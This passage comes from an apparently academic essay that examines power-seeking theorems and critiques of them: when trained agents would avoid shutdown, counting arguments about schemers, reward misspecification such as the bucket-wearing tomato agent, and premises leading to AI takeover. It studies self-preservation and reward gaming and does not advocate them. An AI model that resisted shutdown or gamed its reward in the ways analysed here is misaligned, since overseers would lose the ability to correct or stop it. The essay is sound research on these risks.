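The more interesting question is whether the player leaves the first room. If the reward depends only on the screen at step 1,000, and any screen can have any reward, an agent that always reaches the highest-rewarded screen tends to leave. This is because more screens require leaving than don't, since there are more rooms, point totals and collections of items outside. The ratio of cases where the agent leaves to cases where it stays is at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Turner and Tadepalli prove this on the assumption that more screens require leaving. They don't count the screens, but any player can see that there are many more outside. The proof has to allow for a player who leaves, comes back and waits, so that the trip can't be detected from the final screen, but such cases only add to the number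 who leave.

Instead of scoring every screen separately, a more realistic reward function gives a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch and amulet the player has at the end. Only a key is available in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if all four rewards are positive, a perfect maximiser tends to leave that room by at least three to one, because one can swap the key's reward with that of any of the other three items.

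For learning algorithms, the argument is informal. Suppose an algorithm can explore the first room and three neighbouring ones, and the items have different positive rewards. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that leaves can also finish with a sword, or with both. If the algorithm trains an agent that stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, since otherwise the agent would have left to get the sword. Swapping the two rewards would then make the algorithm train an agent that leaves, so the algorithm is simply retargetable.

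This assumes that the algorithm learns to get the better of the two items, which nobody has proved for any particular algorithm. The assumption also fits poorly with the list of possible endings, which includes having both a sword and a key. That ending is worth more than a key alone whenever both rewards are positive, so an algorithm that discovers it trains agents that leave under every setting. It would then satisfy the definition for the same trivial reason as the Pac-Man who always goes for the cherry. The swap matters only for an algorithm that can fetch either item but never both.

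The argument excludes rewards that are all equal. If every item is worth nothing, the agent will tend to stay where it is, and swapping the rewards can't redirect it because they are all the same.

Some algorithms can't be redirected by changing the rewards. DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its values in a neural network, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge in published experiments. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key, which it needs to leave the first room. Since the item rewards arrive only when the player has an item, DQN would have received only zeros under every version of the reward function and learned the same behaviour. It therefore stays in the first room whatever the rewards are, like the stubborn Pac-Man. Turner and Tadepalli didn't train DQN on shuffled rewards to check this, but the inference is strong if the zero scores mean that it never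 reached the key.

Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that remembers how to get back to places it has found, to be highly retargetable, because it can discover many final collections of items and return to them. They ran no experiment on it. They also speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since an algorithm that can be pointed at many tasks is more useful than one that can do a single thing. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for the starting position and 0 everywhere else. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stand still. If the designer moves the 1 to the final screen of the game, only an algorithm that can find its way through the whole game changes its behaviour.

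### What the random decider has to know

Turner and Tadepalli's random decider also tends to leave the first room, for every reward function. This would dispose of the objection if the decider needed no knowledge of the environment. But it draws a final screen at random from those the player can reach by step 1,000, then executes a policy that produces that screen, rather than pressing buttons at random. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

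The difference is large even in a small world. Suppose the agent in the four-ending world can reach the junction only by pressing the correct one of two buttons ten times in a row, and any wrong press leads to "off". An agent that presses at random gets through once in 1,024 attempts on average. An agent that picks one of the four endings at random and then goes there passes the junction three times in four. Both ignore the rewards. They differ only in that the second knows which ten buttons to press, and the theory's random decider has that knowledge by definition.

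The satisficer, the minimiser and the other rules that depend on expected utility are in the same position. They choose from a set of outcomes, and the theorem assumes that they can bring about whichever one they choose, however badly they choose. The objection about the environment model therefore loses part of its force. The agent no longer has to identify the best outcome, but it must still be able to produce many outcomes, including those a clumsy agent would miss by shutting itself off first.

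One could apply the theorem to a shorter menu that lists only what the agent knows how to do. This makes the assumption realistic and changes the prediction. In the environment with two hidden endings, any rule that ignores labels now tends to go left, as the agent with partial knowledge did. DQN's menu in Montezuma's Revenge contains nothing outside the first room. Retargetability depends on the number of endings the agent can reach in practice, and for a weak learner most of them may be failures.

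### A retargetable process and an ignorant policy

Something must have the required competence, but it needn't be the system that ends up avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process, which takes in a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a policy that may then seek power.

The Q-learner from the four-ending world shows that a training process can be retargetable even if the policies it produces don't represent the other endings. Suppose a researcher trains the learner from scratch on each of the 360 shuffled versions of the rewards in the earlier table, at γ = 0.9 and with enough exploration to find the best ending. Ninety of the resulting policies lead to "off" and 270 lead to the junction. The process is retargetable, since changing the rewards changes where the agent goes. But no policy, written out, refers to the other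 endings or to how many there are. The ability to reach every ending shows up only across all 360 runs, and in each run the environment supplied the information by responding to what the learner tried.

This is a better case for step 3 than the theorems about optimal policies alone. The theorems about world models don't apply to any one of these cards, because each card pursues a single goal. A procedure's tendency to produce policies that avoid shutdown is a fact about the whole collection of cards, so it can be strong even when none of those policies represents shutdown, options or power.

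A system may instead take the parameter as an input while it is running, as a planner does when someone gives it a list of utilities. The system itself is then retargetable, and it must be able to reach each ending on request. In a large world, it probably contains a model of how its actions lead to their results, for the reasons given under the environment-model objection. So retargetability during training is compatible with a policy that knows almost nothing, while retargetability during use tends to require knowing how to reach different endings. Neither kind requires a concept of control, since a planner can serve any utility function without one.

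The cards also depend on the restarts and repeated visits that learning by trial and error needs. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that training an agent to complete a task was not dangerous, because agents of the time couldn't learn action sequences complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes. A training process could become retargetable towards such outcomes only if it let agents rehearse them many times, perhaps in simulation, or produced policies that act competently in situations they have never met. A policy of the second kind can't be a card, because it has to predict, at least roughly, what its actions will lead to in new situations, and those results may include shutdown.

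Turner and Tadepalli speculate that such agents may pursue internal goals over a model of the environment. If so, the counting argument would still help explain why most of their possible goals favour staying on. But these agents would avoid shutdown by predicting it, as the planner does with its "off" state, so they would be poor examples of systems that avoid shutdown without representing it.

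## What "most reward functions" says about the ones developers choose

In the four-ending world, staying on is optimal for 270 of the 360 versions of the reward function. A developer who wants to know whether a machine will resist shutdown needs the probability that the reward function they end up with is one of those 270. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about how likely each version is. The theorems make no such assumption, since they count each version once.

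### How likely each version is

If all 360 versions are equally likely, the probability that the developer picks one that favours staying on is 3/4. If the developer is three times as likely to pick any given version that favours "off" as any given version that favours staying on, the probability falls to 1/2. In general, if versions that favour staying on outnumber those that favour "off" by n to one, the developer must be n times as likely to pick any given "off" version to make the odds even. With one "off" state and 999 other endings, n is 999.

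The count of reward functions is a good guide to which one a developer will choose only if the choice has nothing to do with shutdown. People who choose on purpose can reliably pick a very rare option. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, and an office worker can type one particular string every morning to log in. The number of other strings matters only if the worker has forgotten the password.

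Designers sometimes choose bad reward functions, but their mistakes don't look like random shuffles. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites a simulated agent that was supposed to water tomatoes. It was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The mistaken reward agreed with the intended one as long as the agent could see the plants, whereas a random shuffle would reward dead plants as readily as healthy ones.

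For ordinary tasks, the count may understate the tendency to stay on. A task reward usually depends on doing work, which a machine can't do when it is off. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, can't play chess once it is switched off. But a developer can see this by reading the reward function, without considering any of its shuffled versions.

### One agent and its shuffled values

Thorstad makes a related objection about individual agents. His example is an eight-state environment from Turner and colleagues. At the start, the agent can switch itself off for good or enter a left or right room, and it can't return to the start. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right room the agent can stay in either of these, and in the left room it can stay in only one, though it can move back and forth between the two.

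Suppose the agent values "off" at 3, the two further states on the left at 2 each, the two on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0. It then switches itself off. If "off" swaps values with one of the states on the right, the agent goes right, and if it swaps with one on the left, the agent goes left. There are 1,680 ways to place these numbers on the eight states. For a perfectly far-sighted agent, entering a room is strictly best in 1,210 of them and switching off is strictly best in 321. The rest are ties.

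None of this helps predict what the original agent does, because it acts on the values it has. Thorstad calls facts about the shuffled values "motivationally inert". He suggests they matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the shuffled versions instead.

He doubts this claim and compares the agent to himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two would make robbery the better act, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been a robber. If blackmail and murder are also available, at −150 and −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle the values make a crime the best act. Adding more crimes to the list would raise this share without making him more likely to commit one. He concludes that for a superintelligent agent, too, such facts "do not figure in her current psychology, or in her cognitive development" in a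 way that would be likely to move her towards disaster.

A defender of step 3 can accept the part about current psychology, since step 3 is the claim that an agent need not represent the number of its options. The dispute is about development. Retargetability shows that a training process would have produced different behaviour under different rewards, but not that the rewards could easily have been different. A thermostat with thirty settings, twenty-five of them too hot to sleep in, is fully retargetable, but its owner still sleeps well because they choose one of the other five.

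The comparison with a person has a weakness, though, because long experience shows that human upbringing usually produces people who don't rob old ladies, and AI training has no comparable record. Thorstad replies that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. That may be true, but an agent can know which outcome is better without preferring it. As evidence for his reply, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, what it would do if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies and refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model knew the acceptable answer to a hypothetical question, but it is weak evidence about how a system would act.

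Thorstad's objections have changed over time. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raised five. One, "designer neutrality", was that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agents. It developed into the argument about inert permutations, which shifts the emphasis from what designers can do to what the agent can learn. Another, "amorality", was that the theorems concern agents without much moral understanding or motivation. The example of the old lady came from this objection, which the 2026 paper no longer lists separately. That paper also drops the "wise fool" problem, that theorists imagine agents clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning. Of the five objections, this one bears most directly on whether a capable system could seek power without representing it. In discussing it, Thorstad noted a widespread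 view that sophisticated systems will learn complex internal representations even if their training task is simple.

### The dispute over counting arguments

A similar argument has caused a wider dispute in AI safety. Carlsmith has suggested that training might produce "schemers", models that behave well in order to gain power later, partly because a very wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme. Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never learn anything general.

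Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, and the researchers trained it on only 992. Almost every function that gives the right answers to those 992 gets nearly all the others wrong. Networks trained this way do learn to add, although counting functions would lead us to expect them to fail on new problems. Networks can also represent the functions that fail. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data. These networks usually lay close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

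Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes. The rule gives each of a die's six faces a probability of 1/6, but applying it to every orientation the die could land in implies that the die will often come to rest on a corner. If one counts only two outcomes, that an event happens or that it doesn't, every event gets a probability of 1/2.

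The power-seeking theorems don't rely on this principle, because their proofs only count cases. It comes in when someone uses the count to predict what a machine will do. The addition example concerns which function training finds, whereas premise 1 concerns which rewards make it optimal to stay on, and people choose the rewards. So the example is a stronger objection to counting the goals a trained network might have than to premise 1.

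Belrose and Pope mention a suggestion by the philosopher Michael Huemer that would help the theorems a little, which is to apply indifference only to variables that explain other variables. A reward function helps to explain the policy that training produces, so by this rule it makes more sense to spread probability evenly over reward functions than over policies. But the developer's intentions explain the reward function, and nobody would spread probability evenly over those intentions.

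Defenders of counting arguments point out that the arguments were always meant to give way to other evidence. The blog post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives their general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, then X is much more likely "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". One reply to Belrose and Pope is that researchers now have such a reason in the case of addition, because they have spent years finding methods that generalise. On this view, overfitting was a real danger that engineers overcame, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This reply is less convincing given Belrose and Pope's evidence that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, even though they can represent more bad functions. Other critics concede that a uniform probability over goals is a poor model, but still treat the number of ways to go wrong as weak evidence.

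The theorems still undermine the argument that a machine won't avoid shutdown unless someone designed it to. They show that in suitable environments a reward function can favour staying on even if its developer never thought about shutdown. Estimating how likely that is requires information about the developer.

### Rewards built from features

Another response is to count only reward functions that someone might plausibly write. The theorems allow a different reward for every state, but nobody could choose a trillion rewards separately. Reward code usually uses a few features of the situation, such as the points a player has scored or whether a cube is solved. Turner has proposed keeping the features fixed and shuffling only their weights, provided that the shuffled versions that reverse the choice are also plausible.

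This changes the results, as the four-ending world shows. Suppose that the reward depends only on certain features, that the reward for each distinct value of those features is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, and that the agent is perfectly far-sighted.

| What the reward depends on | Endings with different rewards | Staying on is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| The exact ending | Off; A; B; C | 3 times in 4 |
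| The ending's colour, if A and B share one | Off; A or B; C | 2 times in 3 |
| Whether the machine is running | Off; A, B or C | 1 time in 2 |

Features can also strengthen the tendency. In one of Turner's examples, two endings lie to the left and three to the right, and the count over states guarantees only that at least half of the reward functions favour going right. Each ending has a shape drawn on it, with one kind of shape on the left and two on the right. If the reward depends only on the shape, the guaranteed share rises to two thirds.

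In other cases, the tendency depends on whether the weights are positive or negative. Turner considers a strategy game in which the reward is a weighted sum of the resources a player holds at the end. If any weight is positive, he expects training to produce a player that collects that resource and stays in the game. If all the weights are negative, he expects the player to learn to throw its resources away and have no reason to avoid losing. Shuffling negative weights only gives other sets of negative weights, so every member of that orbit lacks the tendency. He didn't run the training to test these predictions, but they suggest that asking whether a real project's developers would ever reward a system only for having less is more useful than asking what most permutations favour.

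### Dreamland and the division of outcomes

Thorstad also criticizes how the theorems divide the world into states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, where the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the two rooms, so by Turner and colleagues' proposition about actions, agents tend to enter it at every discount rate. The earlier division of "off" into five resting positions worked the same way. With 27 Dreamland states in place of "off" in the four-ending world, a perfectly far-sighted agent with independent uniform rewards would enter Dreamland nine times in ten.

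Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept the result, the threat isn't "durable", because engineers could remove it by teaching agents about Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the Dreamland states are all much alike and value them alike, they give up the state-counting that led them to conclude that agents avoid shutdown.

The first option would work mainly on agents with reward functions that nobody would choose, because Dreamland attracts agents only if their reward functions assign different values to different ways of counting sheep. A reward function for chess or cancer research would assign all 27 states the same value, so Dreamland would be no more attractive than a single "off" state.

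The second option seems right, and we can still count under it. If all 27 states always have the same reward, a shuffle has to move them together as one block. That leaves four blocks, and staying on is again optimal three times in four. But which states form a block depends on which ones differ in reward or which ones the agent distinguishes.

For a system shaped by training, the relevant divisions depend on both the reward code and the system. Suppose the code gives more reward for one sheep-counting state, but the system's sensors give the same reading in all 27. The system can't tell when it has reached the higher-reward state, so it can't choose to stay there. If a system instead pursues goals of its own, the relevant outcomes are the ones it distinguishes internally, so counting them requires knowing how it represents outcomes.

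Predicting the behaviour of a system with internal goals requires knowing its representations, although the theorems seemed to make this unnecessary. Those representations need not include power or even shutdown. Suppose a system sorts outcomes only into "task finished" and "task unfinished". In the middle of a task, it would avoid being switched off because that leads to "unfinished", just as a flat tyre or a lost key would. Once the task is finished, it would have no preference between being off and staying on. Step 3 holds for this system, even though it has no category for shutdown or for options. But an analyst who counted the states of its environment would wrongly predict that it prefers to stay on after finishing.

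### Survival without counting

Some arguments for convergence don't depend on how many outcomes lie on each side of a choice. Tarsney studies an agent that chooses a path through a decision tree with finitely many outcomes. Each strategy gives a probability distribution over the outcomes, which he calls a lottery. His "random agent" maximises expected utility. Its utilities are drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no region of possible utilities, and almost never makes all outcomes equally good. An instrumental goal is weakly convergent if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves it as to choose the alternative, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1.

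If one path offers every lottery that another offers and more, choosing the first is strictly convergent. The extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off, and for some utilities they make it better off. Tarsney argues that survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent could do nothing, which with "a modicum of idealization" leads to the same lottery as being destroyed.

In the four-ending world, this amounts to adding a button at the junction that leads to "off". Going to the junction is then optimal for a perfectly far-sighted agent under every reward function, and switching off at once is equally good only when "off" has the highest reward. Dividing "off" into 27 states does not change this result, as long as the agent can also reach all of them from the junction.

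But the idealisation depends on how finely we divide outcomes. A machine that defies a shutdown order and switches itself off an hour later hasn't brought about the same outcome as one that obeyed, since its operators now know that it will defy them. If we count these as different outcomes, the machine that disobeys no longer has every option of the one that obeys. Tarsney himself says that one real choice will rarely if ever keep open every option that another does, because most choices close off something.

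If neither set of lotteries contains the other, one may still contain a shuffled copy of the other, which guarantees only weak convergence. In one of his examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more options, but an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, so both paths are equally likely.

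Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can be convergent. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two paths available. Path X lets it choose one outcome to rule out and leaves the other three equally likely. Path Y lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is content with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from X and 5/6 from Y. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from X and 1/2 from Y. Which path agents are more likely to choose depends on whether they tend to be easy or hard to please, and ignorance about their goals doesn't settle this.

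The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want that, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney thinks convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many powerful actors, where nobody can get close to absolute power. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

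In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and still finds little support for the usual list of convergent goals. In any one-off choice between two acts, an agent whose desires are random in his sense is equally likely to prefer either. He does find biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that allow more choices later and, in many simple decisions, towards keeping one's present desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute one basis for the last bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

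The bias towards later choices is closest to the power-seeking theorems. Suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. With ten different prizes and independent desires, the agent waits on the first day nine times in ten, because today's prize is the best only one time in ten. The same bias can endanger an agent. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Other things being equal, it is much more likely to play, since playing may lead to more choices. So having more choices and staying alive are separate goals, though they look the same when "off" is a single state.

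Gallow also distinguishes two ways of describing a decision. In a "small world", different acts can lead to the same outcome. In a "grand world", the outcome includes which act the agent chose, so the agent may care about that too. He points out that many formal studies, including Turner and colleagues', start from small worlds, and argues that real agents face grand ones. If he is right, switching off now and switching off later never count as the same outcome, and Tarsney's argument from containment holds at best approximately.

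### From staying on to taking control

Even a proof that real systems tend to avoid shutdown would leave a gap in the argument about human disempowerment, which Thorstad calls "premise shifting". The argument needs the claim that AI systems are likely to pursue some goal so far that success would permanently end humanity's control of its future. Shutdown avoidance would explain why a system already pursuing such a goal is hard to stop, but not why it would pursue one. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other things too.

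Gallow considers two ways to close the gap. One is that keeping options open requires taking resources from people, but he argues that a future without people might offer an agent fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. The other is that the theorems already show that agents gain POWER, but an agent can want POWER in order to save the whales. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about the degree of power-seeking. A state can seek power without destroying its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

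The objection reads the theorems correctly, but it doesn't affect step 3, which isn't about disempowering anyone. It does show where it becomes harder to believe that a system could seek power without representing it. A fitted table can avoid an off-switch that never moves. But people who are losing control of something respond in ways a system may never have encountered in training, and to keep control despite them, the system would have to anticipate what they will do. That probably takes a model of those people and of what they can do to it, which is close to what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness.

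## Whether trained agents pursue the reward they were trained on

The counts so far assume that an agent acts on the reward function it is given. This is true of a planner by construction, because a programmer puts the rewards into it and it adds them up. A trained neural network contains no such list of rewards. Its developers calculate rewards during training, use them to adjust the network, and usually stop calculating them once they release it. Premise 4, that real training comes close enough to the theorems' assumptions, depends on whether the released network still acts to get a high total reward.

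Turner came to think that trained networks mostly don't pursue the reward they were trained on. He argued this in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), and it changed his view of what his own theorems were about.

### What a reward does during training

Turner's argument concerns only policy-gradient methods that work without an environment model, as he specified in a note he added in 2023. These methods adjust a policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, is easy to apply to the four-ending world. Suppose the policy has a parameter x, and the agent goes right at the start, towards the junction, with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 0, it is equally likely to go left or right. After each run, the algorithm adds α × G × (1 − p) to x if the agent went right, and subtracts α × G × p if it went left. G is the discounted total reward of the run and α is a small step size.

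With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and the usual rewards, a run that goes right and ends at A has a G of 7.29, so x rises by 0.36 and p goes from 50% to 59%. A run that goes left has a G of 5.4, so x falls by 0.27 and p goes from 50% to 43%. Both runs make the agent more likely to repeat what it just did, by an amount that depends on the reward. The policy never receives G as an input, and after training only x and similar numbers for the three buttons at the junction remain. If the developer then swapped the rewards of "off" and A, a planner with the new rewards would go to "off", but this policy would keep pressing the same buttons.

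The order in which the agent learns also matters. At first it chooses among A, B and C at random, so going right earns 4.05 on average, less than the 5.4 for "off", and the average update lowers x. Going right becomes the better choice only once the agent picks A at the junction more than about 61% of the time. If x falls quickly, the agent may almost stop visiting the junction before then and settle on "off", even though staying on is optimal.

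### Selection for reward and for whatever comes with it

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He defines the term by behaviour, so an agent can meet the definition without representing reward, much as the two-entry card avoids shutdown without representing shutdown. He claims that training will probably not produce such agents.

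In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to do so, such as recognising and grasping the trash. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because nothing in its training has strengthened pressing the button for its own sake.

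Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get high reward, this doesn't show that trained agents pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for spreading genes without producing creatures that aim to spread their genes.

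Turner contrasts this with value iteration, a planning method that does find an optimal policy. It passes the value of a distant reward back through every state that leads to it, so an enormous reward for taking a drug on the other side of the world would eventually send the agent there to take it. Value iteration is guaranteed to find an optimal policy only if it takes every state and action into account. He observes that a real agent that tried every action once would soon kill itself, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

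Turner states some of the limits of his argument. He thinks some people do care about reward for its own sake, expects AI systems to have weaker motives of that kind, and had not analysed what happens when developers start from a pretrained language model. Others dispute more of the argument. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in 2024, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Systems that search through possible futures for the highest-scoring one are the clearest case. A method without a model of its environment might also produce a network that learns and plans internally. In *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research takes systems that pursue reward or something close to it seriously enough to compare how likely different kinds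 are to take over the world directly. Turner's essay is therefore best read as removing the default assumption that trained agents pursue their reward. Whether a particular system does so depends on how its developers trained it.

Turner's essay still allows for power-seeking. He argues that an intelligent trash-collecting robot would leave the reward button alone because pressing it would change what the robot cares about, and less trash would then reach the bin. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, remarks that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. Turner says this reasoning holds for most internal goals because of instrumental convergence. But the robot would have to understand how its own training works and predict how the next change would affect its behavior.

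### What Turner gave up and what he kept

Turner had earlier defended the study of optimal policies against another AI safety researcher, Richard Ngo. Ngo argued that the optimal policy for a human being would probably be a person born knowing vast amounts of information, which doesn't help predict what people do. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which can look like skill only on very simple tasks. He also thought a fresh network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal. The REINFORCE learner that settles on "off" gets stuck in roughly this way.

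Turner still gave three reasons for studying optimal agents. First, developers often use algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy eventually, at least when the policy is a table, so anyone who thinks a system would be dangerous at the optimum but safe where training stops should be able to explain why. Second, optimal agents are the easier case, so it makes sense to solve that first. Third, an agent needn't be optimal to avoid shutdown. For most goals, people can think of a better plan than switching off, so a capable agent presumably can too.

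Ngo answered that the proofs don't cover neural networks, and that he didn't need to know how to play StarCraft optimally to be confident that a StarCraft program won't take over the world. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him had made Turner's own work much less useful. Turner now thinks his paper with colleagues treats reward as what agents optimise, so he added disclaimers to it, and he edited his later paper with Tadepalli for the same reason. At one point he wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the theorems and sometimes imagined retracting one or both papers. He has also said that he is proud of the first paper and thinks it is well written within its scope.

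His original defence is still partly right. An optimal policy shows which behaviour a reward function would keep reinforcing if training ever reached it. A designer who learns that the highest-scoring policy disables the off-switch has found a fault in the reward function, even if no network would reach that policy. Turner's essay allows for this use. He thinks it helps to ask what training selects for, mainly to come up with possible failures, and then to check whether any plausible mechanism would produce each one.

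He also still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan using an internal utility function over outcomes, with those outcomes defined in the system's own concepts. For example, a system might choose plans by how many diamonds each would produce. The counting arguments then apply to the system's internal utilities and no longer depend on the reward that trained it.

### Goals that fit the training data

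In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) build a theorem on a similar idea. They grant that an agent may not pursue its training reward and that its goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals. They assume that it learns some goal, which they model as its own reward function, and ask which reward functions are consistent with its behavior in training.

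"Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents" divides the environment's states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. It defines the training-compatible goal set as every reward function for which the agent's action in each training state is the best one available. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the agent was rewarded in training for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. Its behaviour in training fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

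The agent then faces a choice in a state it has never seen. One action leads for certain to a terminal shutdown state, and the others lead elsewhere. No training state is reachable from there. Krakovna and Kramar prove that most training-compatible goals favour staying on, in four steps:

1. Exchanging the rewards of two unseen states changes nothing about the agent's behaviour in training, so the new reward function is also training-compatible.
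2. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once. If it can return to some other state again and again, its discounted visits to that state add up to more than 1 once γ is high enough.
3. If shutdown is the best choice, its reward must therefore be larger than that of any such recurrent state. Exchanging the two rewards makes staying on the better choice.
4. As in the earlier counting proofs, exchanges with different recurrent states never produce the same reward function.

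If n recurrent states meet the condition in step 2, the theorem by Turner and Tadepalli gives at least n goals that favour staying on for every goal that favours shutdown, a share of at least n/(n + 1). A higher discount rate raises n because more distant states then meet the condition. A recurrent state one move away meets it whenever γ is above 0, while one ten moves away meets it only when γ is above about 0.82.

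### A coin, a cupboard and four endings

Suppose an agent is trained in a room with two doors, one to a coin and the other to an empty cupboard. It learns to always take the door to the coin. The training-compatible goals are those that value the coin at least as highly as the cupboard. The developer then puts the agent at the start of the four-ending world. Its training does not restrict the rewards it might assign to the six new states.

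With γ = 0.9 and shutdown rewarded only once, an agent that assigns 100 to one new state and 1 to each of the others has the following totals.

| New state worth 100 | Total for "off" | Best total for staying on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 9 | Stay on |
| Off | 90 | 9 | Off |
| Junction | 0.9 | 98.1 | Stay on |
| A, B or C | 0.9 | 810.9 | Stay on |

The last row covers three reward functions, so five of the six favour staying on. The theorem guarantees that at least three in four do so, since A, B and C are the recurrent states.

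How often staying on is optimal depends heavily on whether shutdown gives reward once or repeatedly. Turner and colleagues let "off" keep giving reward, and staying on was then optimal 72.5% of the time at γ = 0.9 with independent uniform rewards. If shutdown gives reward only once, "off" is optimal only when its reward exceeds the junction's reward plus nine times the highest reward among A, B and C, which happens about once in 14,580 draws. A developer should use the first rule if the system's score covers how the world ends up after shutdown, and the second if scoring stops at shutdown.

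The proof also requires that no reward is negative. An agent might lose a point at every step until shutdown, as a robot could if its designer wants it to finish quickly. In an unfamiliar place with nothing to gain, that agent does best by shutting down. Rewards of zero cause a smaller problem, as they did in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that values only coins may assign 0 to everything in the new place, and the argument in step 3 works only if shutdown has a reward above zero.

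### Is the learned goal a random one?

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, the environment is finite, rewards are never negative, the discount rate is high, and the new situation is cut off from the training states. They invite others to relax these assumptions and study how likely they are to hold. Because the compatible set depends on training, their approach partly answers Thorstad's complaint that power-seeking theorems ignore what developers do.

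The weakest assumption is that the trained goal is drawn at random from those compatible with training, and Turner has criticised it. He points to a network that learned to guide a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay near the top-right corner. In new mazes, a goal drawn at random could just as easily reward reaching the bottom-left square. Instead, the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner, much as Turner had predicted from what training had reinforced. CoinRun provides similar evidence, since the agent ran to the end of the level and not to some arbitrary spot.

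Krakovna agreed that one can't generally predict an agent's behaviour from the compatible set alone, but she claims that one can predict shutdown avoidance without knowing which goal the agent has. This is plausible for the mouse, because it can't reach the cheese or the corner if it is switched off. But that prediction follows from what those two goals have in common and doesn't require counting random goals. It would fail for an agent that had learned to end each run as soon as possible.

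### Whether not resisting shutdown carries over

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, ask whether a system that allows shutdown in one environment will still allow it in a slightly different one. They treat shutdown as a set of states the agent can't leave.

The first result covers near-optimal policies. Suppose every policy whose value is within 0.1 of the optimum reaches shutdown within 20 steps on average. Then in a similar enough environment, every policy within 0.05 of the optimum reaches shutdown within 21 steps on average. Two environments are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other that gives nearly the same reward and whose actions lead to nearly equivalent states.

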